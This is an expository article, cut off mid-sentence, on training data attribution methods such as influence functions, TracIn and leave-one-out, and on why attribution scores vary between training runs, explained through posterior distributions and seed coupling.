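# Training data attribution as a posterior distribution

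## What training data attribution measures and why its scores change between training runs

Training data attribution estimates how much a training example, or group of examples, affects a trained model's behaviour on a chosen input. In the 1970s and 1980s, Cook and other statisticians worked out how much a single observation changes a fitted regression. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers have since used it to find mislabelled images, detect poisoned data and trace a model's mistakes to the training examples responsible.

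Suppose a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images of handwritten digits, classifies about 97% of new images correctly but mistakes one particular 6 for another digit. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows such a 6 next to the training images with the strongest scores for and against it. The training images that caused the mistake may be untidy 6s that someone labelled as 5s, in which case correcting the labels would help. They may also be correctly labelled 5s that look so much like this 6 that the network confuses them, and the remedy is then to add more 6s of this shape to the training data.

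A network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights, written together as $\theta$. Its loss on an example $z$, written $\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$, is small when the output matches the label and large when it does not. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over the training set is low. To measure what a training image $z_j$ did for a test image $z$, one trains the network twice, once on all the data and once without $z_j$, and subtracts:

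$$\tau(z_j, z) = \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus j}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_{\setminus j}$ stands for the parameters after training without $z_j$. This is leave-one-out attribution, which the field usually treats as ground truth. It is the loss without the training example minus the loss with it. If the loss on the 6 is 2.0 with a certain training image and 1.4 without it, the attribution is −0.6, and the image was doing harm. A positive attribution means the loss is higher without the image, so the image was helping. The training images suspected of causing the model to misread the 6 are therefore those with strongly negative attributions.

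The definition can miss the influence of duplicated examples. If the data contain two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing, even though deleting both would have a large effect. It also takes a lot of computation, since it requires a separate training run for every training example.

### Estimators that avoid retraining

The substitutes that take little compute all start from gradients. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$ contains the slope of the loss on $z$ with respect to each parameter, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers that loss.

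Influence functions replace deletion with a slight change of weight. Koh and Liang add a small extra multiple $\epsilon$ of the loss on $z_j$ to the average training loss and ask where the minimum moves. At a minimum the gradient is zero; expanding that condition to first order in $\epsilon$ shows that the parameters shift at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_j;\theta)$. The matrix $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average training loss and so describes its curvature, that is, how sharply the loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum in each direction. Deleting one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, which gives

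$$\tau_{\text{IF}}(z_j,z) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_j;\theta)$$

Removing $z_j$ from the training set shifts the parameters, furthest in the directions where the average loss is flattest, and the formula converts that shift into a change in test loss. Some papers, including *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023), write the formula with a minus sign and without the $1/n$. That version describes adding weight to an example, so a helpful example gets a negative score.

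The method works well where its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission for 20,000 diabetic patients. They first removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have identified these four children as the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child.

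Grad-Dot leaves the Hessian out. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the test example, the score is their dot product:

$$\tau_{\text{GD}} = g_j^\top g$$

It is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test example. Grad-Cos divides by the lengths of the two gradients:

$$\tau_{\text{GC}} = \frac{g_j^\top g}{\|g_j\|\,\|g\|}$$

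Only the angle between the gradients counts here, so a badly fitted training example with a huge gradient cannot dominate the ranking.

Both go back to Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, who asked how much one more training step on one input would change the network's output on another. They worked with outputs on purpose, because with noisy labels the loss gradients left at the end of training point in more or less random directions. Nguyen and colleagues restate the idea for losses as the additional-training-step variant:

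$$\tau_{\text{ATS}}(z_j,z) = \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{+j}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$$

We can train the finished network for one more step on $z_j$ to reach $\theta_{+j}$ and record the change in test loss. For a small step of size $\eta$, that change is roughly $-\eta$ times Grad-Dot, so a helpful example again gets a negative score.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the whole of training. In its ideal form, each time training uses $z_j$ the method credits $z_j$ with the fall in test loss at that step, and the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total fall from start to finish. The practical form uses saved snapshots of the network, or checkpoints, with parameters $\theta_i$ and step sizes $\eta_i$:

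$$\tau_{\text{TracIn}}(z_j,z) = \sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_j;\theta_i)^\top\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_i)$$

This is Grad-Dot summed over the course of training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that the ideal form almost certainly gives two identical training examples different scores, because training uses them at different moments. The checkpoint form gives them the same score.

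### Why two runs on the same data differ

Leave-one-out attribution compares two training runs, but two runs differ even when they use the same data. Training starts from random initial weights and processes the data in small batches, usually in a new random order for each pass, or epoch. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list further sources of chance: random cropping and flipping of images, dropout (which disables random parts of the network during training), and low-level graphics-processor libraries that give up exact repeatability to run faster. Reusing the same seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes most of these repeatable. It does not control the randomness in the libraries, which an engineer can only switch off, and doing so slows training.

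To separate the sources of randomness, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it 100 times for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Accuracy stayed near 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but individual predictions varied much more. On average, two networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test images, and two that differed only in shuffling disagreed on 10.6 per cent. Summers and Dinneen also changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and the disagreement was again 10.6 per cent.

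The shape of the loss explains this instability. For a linear classifier with the usual loss, the surface is convex, so it has one lowest level, and training reaches it from any starting point. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit change to linear models, no test prediction changed. The instability appeared in networks with one hidden layer, where the loss is non-convex and has many valleys of about the same depth. Each training step starts from where the last one ended, so a tiny early displacement can lead to a different valley.

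In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined this with all training noise switched off. They copied a network at a chosen point in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A rise in loss along that line means that a barrier separates the copies. Slightly changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier, but the same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not remove the barrier, which suggests that the copies compute different functions.

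Summers and Dinneen found that the effect of randomness declined more slowly. When they held everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then introduced randomness, final accuracy varied nearly as much as when training was random from the start. The two findings are compatible because Kwok and colleagues perturbed training once, whereas Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness until the end. Even networks in the same valley of the loss landscape can differ in their loss on an individual example, which is what attribution concerns. Starting from a pretrained network makes training much more stable, though Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made the fine-tuning of language models less stable.

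Removing a training example changes at least one batch and every training step after it. So even if both runs use the same seed, the difference in their test loss combines the effect of what the network learned from the example with the divergence that any small change to training would have caused.

### Posterior and p-value

Statistics has a vocabulary for this. A prior is a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data come in; for a network it might be a bell curve around zero, which makes small weights more plausible than large ones. The posterior is the distribution after one takes the training data into account. Settings that fit the data gain probability and settings that fit badly lose it, according to Bayes' rule:

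$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set. On this view a trained network is one draw from many that the data would have allowed. Nobody can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly, so researchers often train several networks from different seeds, a deep ensemble, and treat them as approximate draws. An attribution computed from such draws has a distribution too, and Nguyen and colleagues make that the definition.

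A p-value helps judge whether an average differs from zero by more than noise would explain. Suppose the average attribution of one training image over ten pairs of runs is 0.02. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least that far from zero if the true average were exactly zero. A small p-value, usually below 0.05, means chance alone would rarely produce such a result. The p-value is not the probability that the image has no effect, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

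### Early evidence of instability

Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and retrained effects on a very small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for larger networks. They first used Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining, mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

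On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for the small convolutional network and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The correlation also varied by test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for a single small network. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, removing it lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 for the small LeNet network but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for the 18-layer ResNet.

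These numbers mainly measure the estimator's error. Following Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues removed the example and continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. This keeps the network near the loss minimum where it started and leaves out most of the variation between seeds. They checked that this shortcut agreed with retraining from scratch, but only in cases small enough for full retraining to be practical.

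Their ImageNet experiment bears more directly on the ground truth. For two test images, they retrained the network for two extra epochs without each of the 50 top-scoring training images and found correlations below 0.15. When they trained the original network for the same two epochs with nothing removed, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of that size can outweigh the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million, so a low correlation there is weak evidence about the estimator. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the fragility experiments and scrutinised the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions.

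In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) focus on how scores vary between training runs. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 1 on 1,000 MNIST images, and A from B on about 800 images from CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. They changed one thing at a time (initial weights, data order or batch size), scored every training example for each of 200 test examples, and correlated the scores between pairs of networks. They also varied initial weights and data order together, averaged the scores over 20 networks, and compared that average with one from 20 other networks. The table gives the Spearman correlations for MNIST. Representer point selection, in the last row, scores training examples by their similarity to the test example in the network's last hidden layer.

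| Method | New initial weights | New data order | Pairs of single networks | Averages over 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.693 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.709 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.604 | 0.749 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.867 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.991 |
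| Representer points | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.935 | 0.995 |

Leave-one-out scores, the supposed gold standard, hardly agreed between training runs. On CoMNIST, with new initial weights, the top tenth of training examples in one run shared 11.6 per cent of its members with the top tenth in another, while random lists would share 10 per cent. Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all the methods extremely sensitive. That is fair for leave-one-out and influence functions, but too strong for the gradient methods, where most of the correlations are well above 0.6.

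They recommended averaging scores over many runs and reporting the expected score. This made scores from the gradient methods more stable but did little for leave-one-out. On CoMNIST, the correlation between two leave-one-out averages, each over 20 runs, was still about zero. This is not very surprising, because these networks classify almost every image correctly, so deleting one example in a thousand changes very little, and averaging 20 runs reduces the noise by a factor of only about four and a half.

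A stable score can still be wrong. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added training images with a hidden trigger and a false label, then checked whether the averaged scores identified them. Every method they tested succeeded on MNIST, but only Grad-Cos and the two forms of TracIn succeeded on CoMNIST. Representer points failed there, although they were the most stable method in the MNIST rankings.

Recent work has not settled how general the problem is. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of two MNIST images of the same class and left the rest of the training sequence unchanged. The first image scored high when training used it early and much lower when it came second. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) covers online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own generated attempts. For one trained model, a gradient-based score separated the attempts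 better than chance (0.624, where 0.5 is chance), but on a fresh set of attempts from the same model the result fell to 0.526, indistinguishable from chance. By contrast, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports fairly reproducible rankings for models of tabular data, with stability scores of 0.85 for influence functions and 0.80 for TracIn across seeds and checkpoints. Those figures measure the stability of the estimators, not the effect of retraining, and the two methods could each be reproducible while disagreeing about which training tasks mattered.

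Suppose an engineer deletes a training image because its attribution score from one training run suggests that it led the model to misread a 6. The engineer is assuming that another run would give a similar result. To check that assumption, we need to know when a score reflects the data and not just chance variation in a single run.

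## The theoretical case for treating an attribution as a distribution

The leave-one-out formula subtracts the loss of one network from the loss of another, as if each dataset produced exactly one network. Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that it does not. A training set $\mathcal{D}$ fixes only a posterior, $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$, and removing $z_j$ leaves a smaller dataset, $\mathcal{D}_{\setminus j}$, with a slightly different one. An attribution should measure the effect of changing the data, and changing the data moves the whole posterior. So Nguyen and colleagues define the attribution as a difference in loss between a draw from each posterior:

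$$\tau(z_j,z\mid\mathcal{D}) = \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus j}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\setminus j}\sim p(\theta_{\setminus j}\mid\mathcal{D}_{\setminus j}),\quad \theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$$

Both terms in the subtraction are now random, so the attribution has a mean, a spread and some probability of being positive rather than negative. A single leave-one-out experiment gives one draw from this distribution.

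They also mention an alternative. In practice people want to explain one specific model, so one could hold that model fixed, call it $\hat\theta$, and let only the retrained one vary:

$$\tau_{\text{fixed}}(z_j,z) = \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus j}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\hat\theta),\qquad \theta_{\setminus j}\sim p(\theta_{\setminus j}\mid\mathcal{D}_{\setminus j})$$

This attribution is still random because the reduced dataset does not determine a unique network either. Nguyen and colleagues use the version with two random terms in their study.

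The argument also works without Bayes' rule. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats the training procedure as a sampler. Random initial weights and batches produce a distribution of final weights, each training run is one sample from it, and removing an example changes the distribution. This version has no prior. Its distribution describes how often training produces each network, whereas a posterior describes how plausible each network is given the data. The two distributions can differ, as the Gaussian example below shows.

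A Bayesian starting point can also lead to different definitions of attribution. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores training examples by how much the model's uncertainty about a prediction grows when they are missing. Under this definition, an example can score highly without raising or lowering the loss.

### Three distributions that share a name

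"The distribution of an attribution" can mean three things. One is the distribution of leave-one-out attributions, as defined above. Its spread is a property of the data and the training procedure, so retraining more times estimates the spread more precisely but does not reduce it.

An estimator such as an influence function has a distribution of its own. The formula uses one trained network and its gradients, so each draw of $\theta$ from $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$ gives another score. It doesn't use the posterior without $z_j$, so the spread of these scores measures how much the gradients differ between networks trained on the full data. This spread may be much larger or smaller than that of the leave-one-out attributions.

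An estimator may also measure a different quantity from the one intended. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has a definite meaning only once one specifies the behaviour of interest, the change to the data and the process that turns that change into a new model. They tested this on a logistic regression for small images of clothing. The model has a single optimum, so training noise could not explain any disagreement between rankings. Ranking examples by the effect of one extra gradient step produced an order almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse-Hessian formula.

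Finally, the estimate of the mean attribution is uncertain. The standard error of an average over $T$ independent attributions is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so it approaches zero as $T$ grows. A p-value depends on this standard error, so with enough runs an effect can be highly statistically significant and still be far too small to notice after retraining once.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate these quantities by writing a retrained model's output as an expected output plus training noise, and an estimator's prediction as an expected prediction plus its own noise. They measured the ratio of the variance due to training noise to the variance in expected output between random subsets of the training data. It was 3.43 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language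 model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. On CIFAR-10, a new seed therefore changed the output more than a new subset of the data did. Averaging over five seeds would reduce that ratio to about 0.69. These experiments changed many training examples at once, and a single example has a far weaker effect.

### What the mean leaves out

Karthikeyan and Søgaard's remedy for unstable scores was to report the expected score. There is a good argument for that. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any prediction $\hat f$ of a retrained model's output $f$ into two parts:

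$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term, which is zero when the prediction equals the mean. The mean is therefore the best single-number prediction. But the second term determines how good that prediction is, and it can't be calculated from the mean alone.

Panda and colleagues describe two harmful training examples whose removal has the same mean effect on accuracy. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by a full point, but only in one training run out of ten. An engineer who plans to retrain once should remove the first, since removing the second will probably achieve nothing. An engineer who can train twenty networks and keep the best should prefer to remove the second, which has an 88 per cent chance of producing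 the full-point gain in at least one run.

Comparing only mean outputs can also miss a change in their spread. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more across training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that one should trust an attribution only if it is large compared with its variation. They compare the standard deviation, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}$, with $\mathbb{E}|\tau|$, the average size of the attribution regardless of sign. Taken literally, this test is too lenient. If $\tau$ is normally distributed around zero, the example has no effect on average, yet $\mathbb{E}|\tau|$ is still about 0.8 standard deviations. A safer signal-to-noise ratio divides $|\mathbb{E}[\tau]|$, the distance of the mean from zero, by the standard deviation.

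### A model simple enough to solve

How large should one expect this ratio to be? Suppose someone has $n$ measurements from a bell curve with known standard deviation $\sigma$ and wants to estimate its mean, $\theta$. With a flat prior, which favours no value of $\theta$ in advance, the posterior is

$$\theta\mid\mathcal{D}\;\sim\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(\bar y,\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the measurements. Now remove a measurement that lies $r$ above the average. The average of the rest is $\bar y - r/(n-1)$, so the centre of the posterior moves by about $r/n$. Its variance becomes $\sigma^2/(n-1)$, which is almost the same as before.

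Draw one value from each posterior, independently. The variances add, so the difference between the draws has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and

$$\text{signal-to-noise}\;\approx\;\frac{r/n}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\;=\;\frac{r}{\sigma\sqrt{2n}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments use an MNIST training set of $n = 150$ images. If $r = 2\sigma$, the measurement is more extreme than about 95 per cent of the others. The shift is then $0.013\sigma$ and the noise is $0.115\sigma$, so the ratio of shift to noise is also about 0.115. Averaging $T$ draws on each side multiplies this ratio by $\sqrt{T}$. Reaching a t-value of 2 (the average divided by its standard error, with 2 roughly the usual threshold for significance) therefore takes about 300 draws per side. With 60,000 measurements, the size of the full MNIST training set, it would take about 120,000.

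This model is stable, with one parameter and an exact solution, and the removed measurement is an outlier with a known effect. The noise still dominates because deleting one of $n$ measurements moves the posterior by an amount proportional to $1/n$, while the posterior's width shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 150$, a measurement would have to lie about 17 standard deviations from the average for the ratio to reach 1. A low ratio for a deep network is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with deep learning or that the training example had no effect.

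The example also shows that the posterior differs from the distribution of training runs. "Training" here means computing an average, which gives the same answer every time. Under Mlodozeniec and colleagues' definition, the effect of removing the measurement is therefore exactly $-r/(n-1)$, with no spread, even though the posterior is $0.08\sigma$ wide. Deep networks also vary between seeds, and there is no simple formula for how that variation shrinks as the dataset grows.

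### The spread depends on how the draws are matched

The calculation above assumed independent draws, and the definition does not require them. Write the two draws as

$$\theta = \bar y + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,u,\qquad \theta_{\setminus j} = \bar y - \frac{r}{n-1} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,u'$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are random numbers from a standard bell curve. If both sides use the same random number, so that $u' = u$, the difference becomes

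$$\theta_{\setminus j}-\theta = -\frac{r}{n-1} + \sigma u\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The bracket is about $1/(2n^{3/2})$. For $n = 150$, the noise falls from $0.115\sigma$ to $0.00027\sigma$, the signal-to-noise ratio rises to about 49, and a single pair of draws is enough to detect the effect. If instead $u' = -u$, the noise rises to $0.16\sigma$, which is worse than with independent draws. Each side's posterior and the mean difference are the same in all these cases.

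In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus j})\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)\big) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus j}),\,\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)\big)$$

The two posteriors determine the variances but not the covariance. The covariance depends on the coupling, which is the rule for matching draws from the posterior with the example to draws from the posterior without it. The attribution therefore has a definite mean, but its spread is undefined until someone chooses a coupling.

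Nguyen and colleagues make this choice in their formula for the variance, which compares every one of the $T$ models trained with $z_j$ with every one of the $T$ models trained without it:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\tau] = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t,t'}\Big(\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^{(t)}_{\setminus j}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\theta^{(t')}) - \mathbb{E}[\tau]\Big)^2$$

Summing over all combinations removes the covariance, so the formula gives the variance under independent draws. Yet their experiments contain natural pairs of runs, trained from the same initial weights with and without $z_j$. They remove $z_j$ by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which need not change the other images' places in the batches. The formula ignores any noise cancellation within these pairs.

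Coupling also matters when comparing an estimator with retraining. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, with $n = 150$ and $r = 2$ as before, and a test measurement $x$ also lies 2 above the average and has loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The Hessian is 1, so the influence function is $(x-\theta)(y_j-\theta)/n$, where $y_j$ is the removed measurement.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
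| Leave-one-out, independent draws | 0.027 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Leave-one-out, shared random number | 0.027 | 0.0016 | 16 |
| Influence function | 0.027 | 0.0022 | 12 |

The influence function has the right mean and about a hundredth of the spread of independent retraining. The natural comparison is with matched draws, because an influence function takes one model and calculates how far removal would shift it. Nguyen and colleagues warn against estimators that are much more stable than the ground truth, and call one of them overconfident, but that criticism would be unfair in this example.

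### Does sharing a seed work like sharing a random number?

In simulation studies, using the same random seeds for both conditions often makes the estimated difference between them more precise. Statisticians call this common random numbers, and *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends it for comparing learning algorithms. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used it to compare a simulated economy with and without a basic income, where the government learns its own tax policy. Over 22 seeds, wealth inequality under the two policies had a correlation of 0.96 when the government aimed for both growth and equality. The estimated effect of the basic income on the inequality index was −0.039, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.052 to −0.027 with matched seeds, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the same runs as independent.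 Sharma suggests that a given seed tends to lead to the same kind of tax regime whether or not there is a basic income. If the correlation were negative, matching seeds would make the estimate less precise.

For a deep network trained from scratch, the correlation may be close to zero. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one weight by the smallest possible amount made networks disagree about as often as changing the data order did. Removing a training example is at least as large a disturbance. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the same initial weights for both models in each leave-one-out comparison, and their scores still hardly correlated between seeds.

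Kwok and colleagues found that the effect of a small disturbance fades quickly as training proceeds. Matched runs should therefore stay closer together when they branch from a partly trained network that is past its most sensitive phase, although they miss whatever the example contributed before the branch. Even with perfect matching, attributions would still vary because the image's effect really does differ between networks. One network may learn something from an image that another has already learned from other images.

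### Explaining a deployed model

Suppose a company has deployed the network that misread the 6 and wants to know which training images were responsible. It needs scores for this particular network, not for the average network that the same data might have produced. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, point out that repeated retraining can't provide these, because the scores it gives are the same for every network the algorithm produces. They instead add up each example's contribution over the batches used in the actual run.

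Shared randomness suits the company's question best. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. If we fix the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, the network's output depends only on the data. They differentiate through the whole training run to predict the effect of removing data. When they removed random sets of 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Averaging such predictions over many seeds gives the ordinary mean attribution, but the mean does not determine the answer for a single seed.

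But the method works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, and standard training often isn't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data in those steps. Without smoothness, the same-seed comparison still has an exact answer, but it may be of little use. If removing an irrelevant image changes the loss on the 6 just as much as removing the image being studied, the company has measured how sensitive training is but learned nothing about that image.

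An alternative, the fixed-model definition of Nguyen and colleagues, keeps $\hat\theta$ and draws the retrained network afresh, so its scores also depend on chance variation in the deployed model. In the Gaussian example, a draw typically lies $0.08\sigma$ from the centre of the posterior, six times the shift caused by removing the measurement. If the deployed network has an unusually high loss on the 6, almost any retrained network will do better, and nearly every training image will appear harmful. This error is the same for all training images, so it does not affect their ranking, but it can reverse the sign of their scores.

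Subtracting a baseline solves this. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers an auditor who has the final network and the training data but cannot rerun the original training. The auditor trains the network further on all the data, and separately on all the data except $z_j$, with the same random choices in both runs. The score is the difference between the two results, averaged over several random orders. The subtraction cancels the effect of further training alone, so the score measures the network's present sensitivity to the example, which is not necessarily what the example contributed during the original training.

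### Deciding what to delete

An engineer who plans to clean the data and retrain, by contrast, will get the next network from a new run, and even reusing the old seed may not keep it close to the present one. If the engineer wants to know whether deletion helps on average, the coupling changes only the number of runs needed to find out, not the answer. Matched runs are therefore worth trying wherever their losses turn out to be positively correlated.

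Independent draws are the right model for what will happen in the next run. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.115, one new draw after the deletion differs from the old one in the expected direction about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nothing were deleted. Nguyen and colleagues' warning therefore applies in full to this engineer, no matter how clearly matched draws reveal the effect. Deleting several examples that act in the same direction improves the odds, because their shifts add up while the noise stays nearly constant. If nine of the 150 measurements lay $2\sigma$ above the average, removing them all would raise the ratio to about 1.1, and the change would go in the expected direction about 86 per cent of the time.

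## Sampling attributions by retraining with new seeds and batch orders

Estimating the distribution of an attribution requires many networks trained with a given image and many trained without it. Nguyen and colleagues obtain them by retraining. Their main experiment uses a training set of 150 MNIST images, 50 from each of three digits, and a network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. For a training image $z_j$ and a test image $z$, the procedure is as follows.

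1. Choose ten random seeds.
2. For each seed, train the network on all the data for 15 epochs and save a checkpoint after each of the last five. This gives 50 networks.
3. For each seed, return to the same initial weights and train again, but multiply the loss on $z_j$ by zero. Save the last five checkpoints, which gives another 50 networks.
4. Compute the loss on $z$ for all 100 networks. The average loss without $z_j$ minus the average loss with it estimates the mean attribution, and the differences between individual networks give the spread.

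The experiment has two versions. In DE-Init (deep ensemble with random initialisation), each seed gives new initial weights. In DE-Batch, all ten runs start from the same weights, and the seed changes only how the images are shuffled into batches.

Multiplying the loss on $z_j$ by zero is equivalent to deleting $z_j$ only if the network processes each image separately. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over the batch, so in a network that uses it, $z_j$ would still affect the other images in its batch.

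### The cost

All training images share the same ten full-data runs, so $n$ training images require $10(n+1)$ runs, or 1,510 for the 150 MNIST images and 5,010 for the 500 CIFAR-10 images in a second experiment. The runs are short. With 32 images per batch, an MNIST run updates the weights 75 times, and a 30-epoch CIFAR-10 run updates them 480 times. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images and would need 600,010 runs, so Nguyen and colleagues studied only 100 of those images, which still takes 1,010 runs.

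The compute required grows at least with the square of the dataset size, because a larger dataset needs more runs and each run takes longer for a fixed number of epochs. It could grow with the cube, because the number of independent draws needed to detect an effect in the Gaussian example above was proportional to $n$.

Retraining without $z_j$ does not depend on the test image, so the same 1,510 training runs cover all 900 test images, or 135,000 train-test pairs. Adding a test image requires only computing its loss under the 7,550 saved networks, with no further training.

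But sharing the networks makes the scores depend on each other. Suppose the 50 full-data networks' average loss on the misread 6 happens to be 0.05 too high. All 150 training images then get a score for that 6 that is 0.05 too low. If the losses of all the networks vary equally and independently, the errors in any two of these scores have a correlation of one half, because half of the variance in each error comes from the shared full-data networks. Errors also spread across test images, because a network that does badly on one untidy 6 will probably do badly on similar ones. The 135,000 scores therefore contain much less evidence than 135,000 separate experiments would, and false alarms will tend to come in clusters.

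### What varies between the draws

New initial weights usually lead training to a different valley of the loss landscape, so DE-Init compares networks that may have learned the task in different ways. DE-Batch measures only how much the attribution varies among networks trained from the same initial weights. Different initial weights might change both the mean and the spread.

Nguyen and colleagues found less variation from shuffling than from initial weights, whereas Summers and Dinneen found about the same amount from each. The length of training may explain this difference. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 epochs, while Nguyen and colleagues trained for 75 updates, which left two networks with the same initial weights little time to diverge.

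The five checkpoints from each run are meant to capture variation within a valley. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gives the theory behind this. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small batches, first moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it when the step size is constant. With suitable settings, the parameter values it visits approximate a posterior around that minimum.

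Nguyen and colleagues' runs fit this theory poorly because they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and because only 20 updates separate the first MNIST checkpoint from the last. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, 2025) instead trained each network first and then continued with SGD at a constant learning rate tuned for the purpose. They used 100 checkpoints for most networks and 25 for the largest.

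Nguyen and colleagues describe their scheme as independent sampling around each of ten centres. Checkpoints a few updates apart are not independent, however. If the losses of two checkpoints from the same run have correlation $\rho$, then $K$ runs with $m$ checkpoints each are worth

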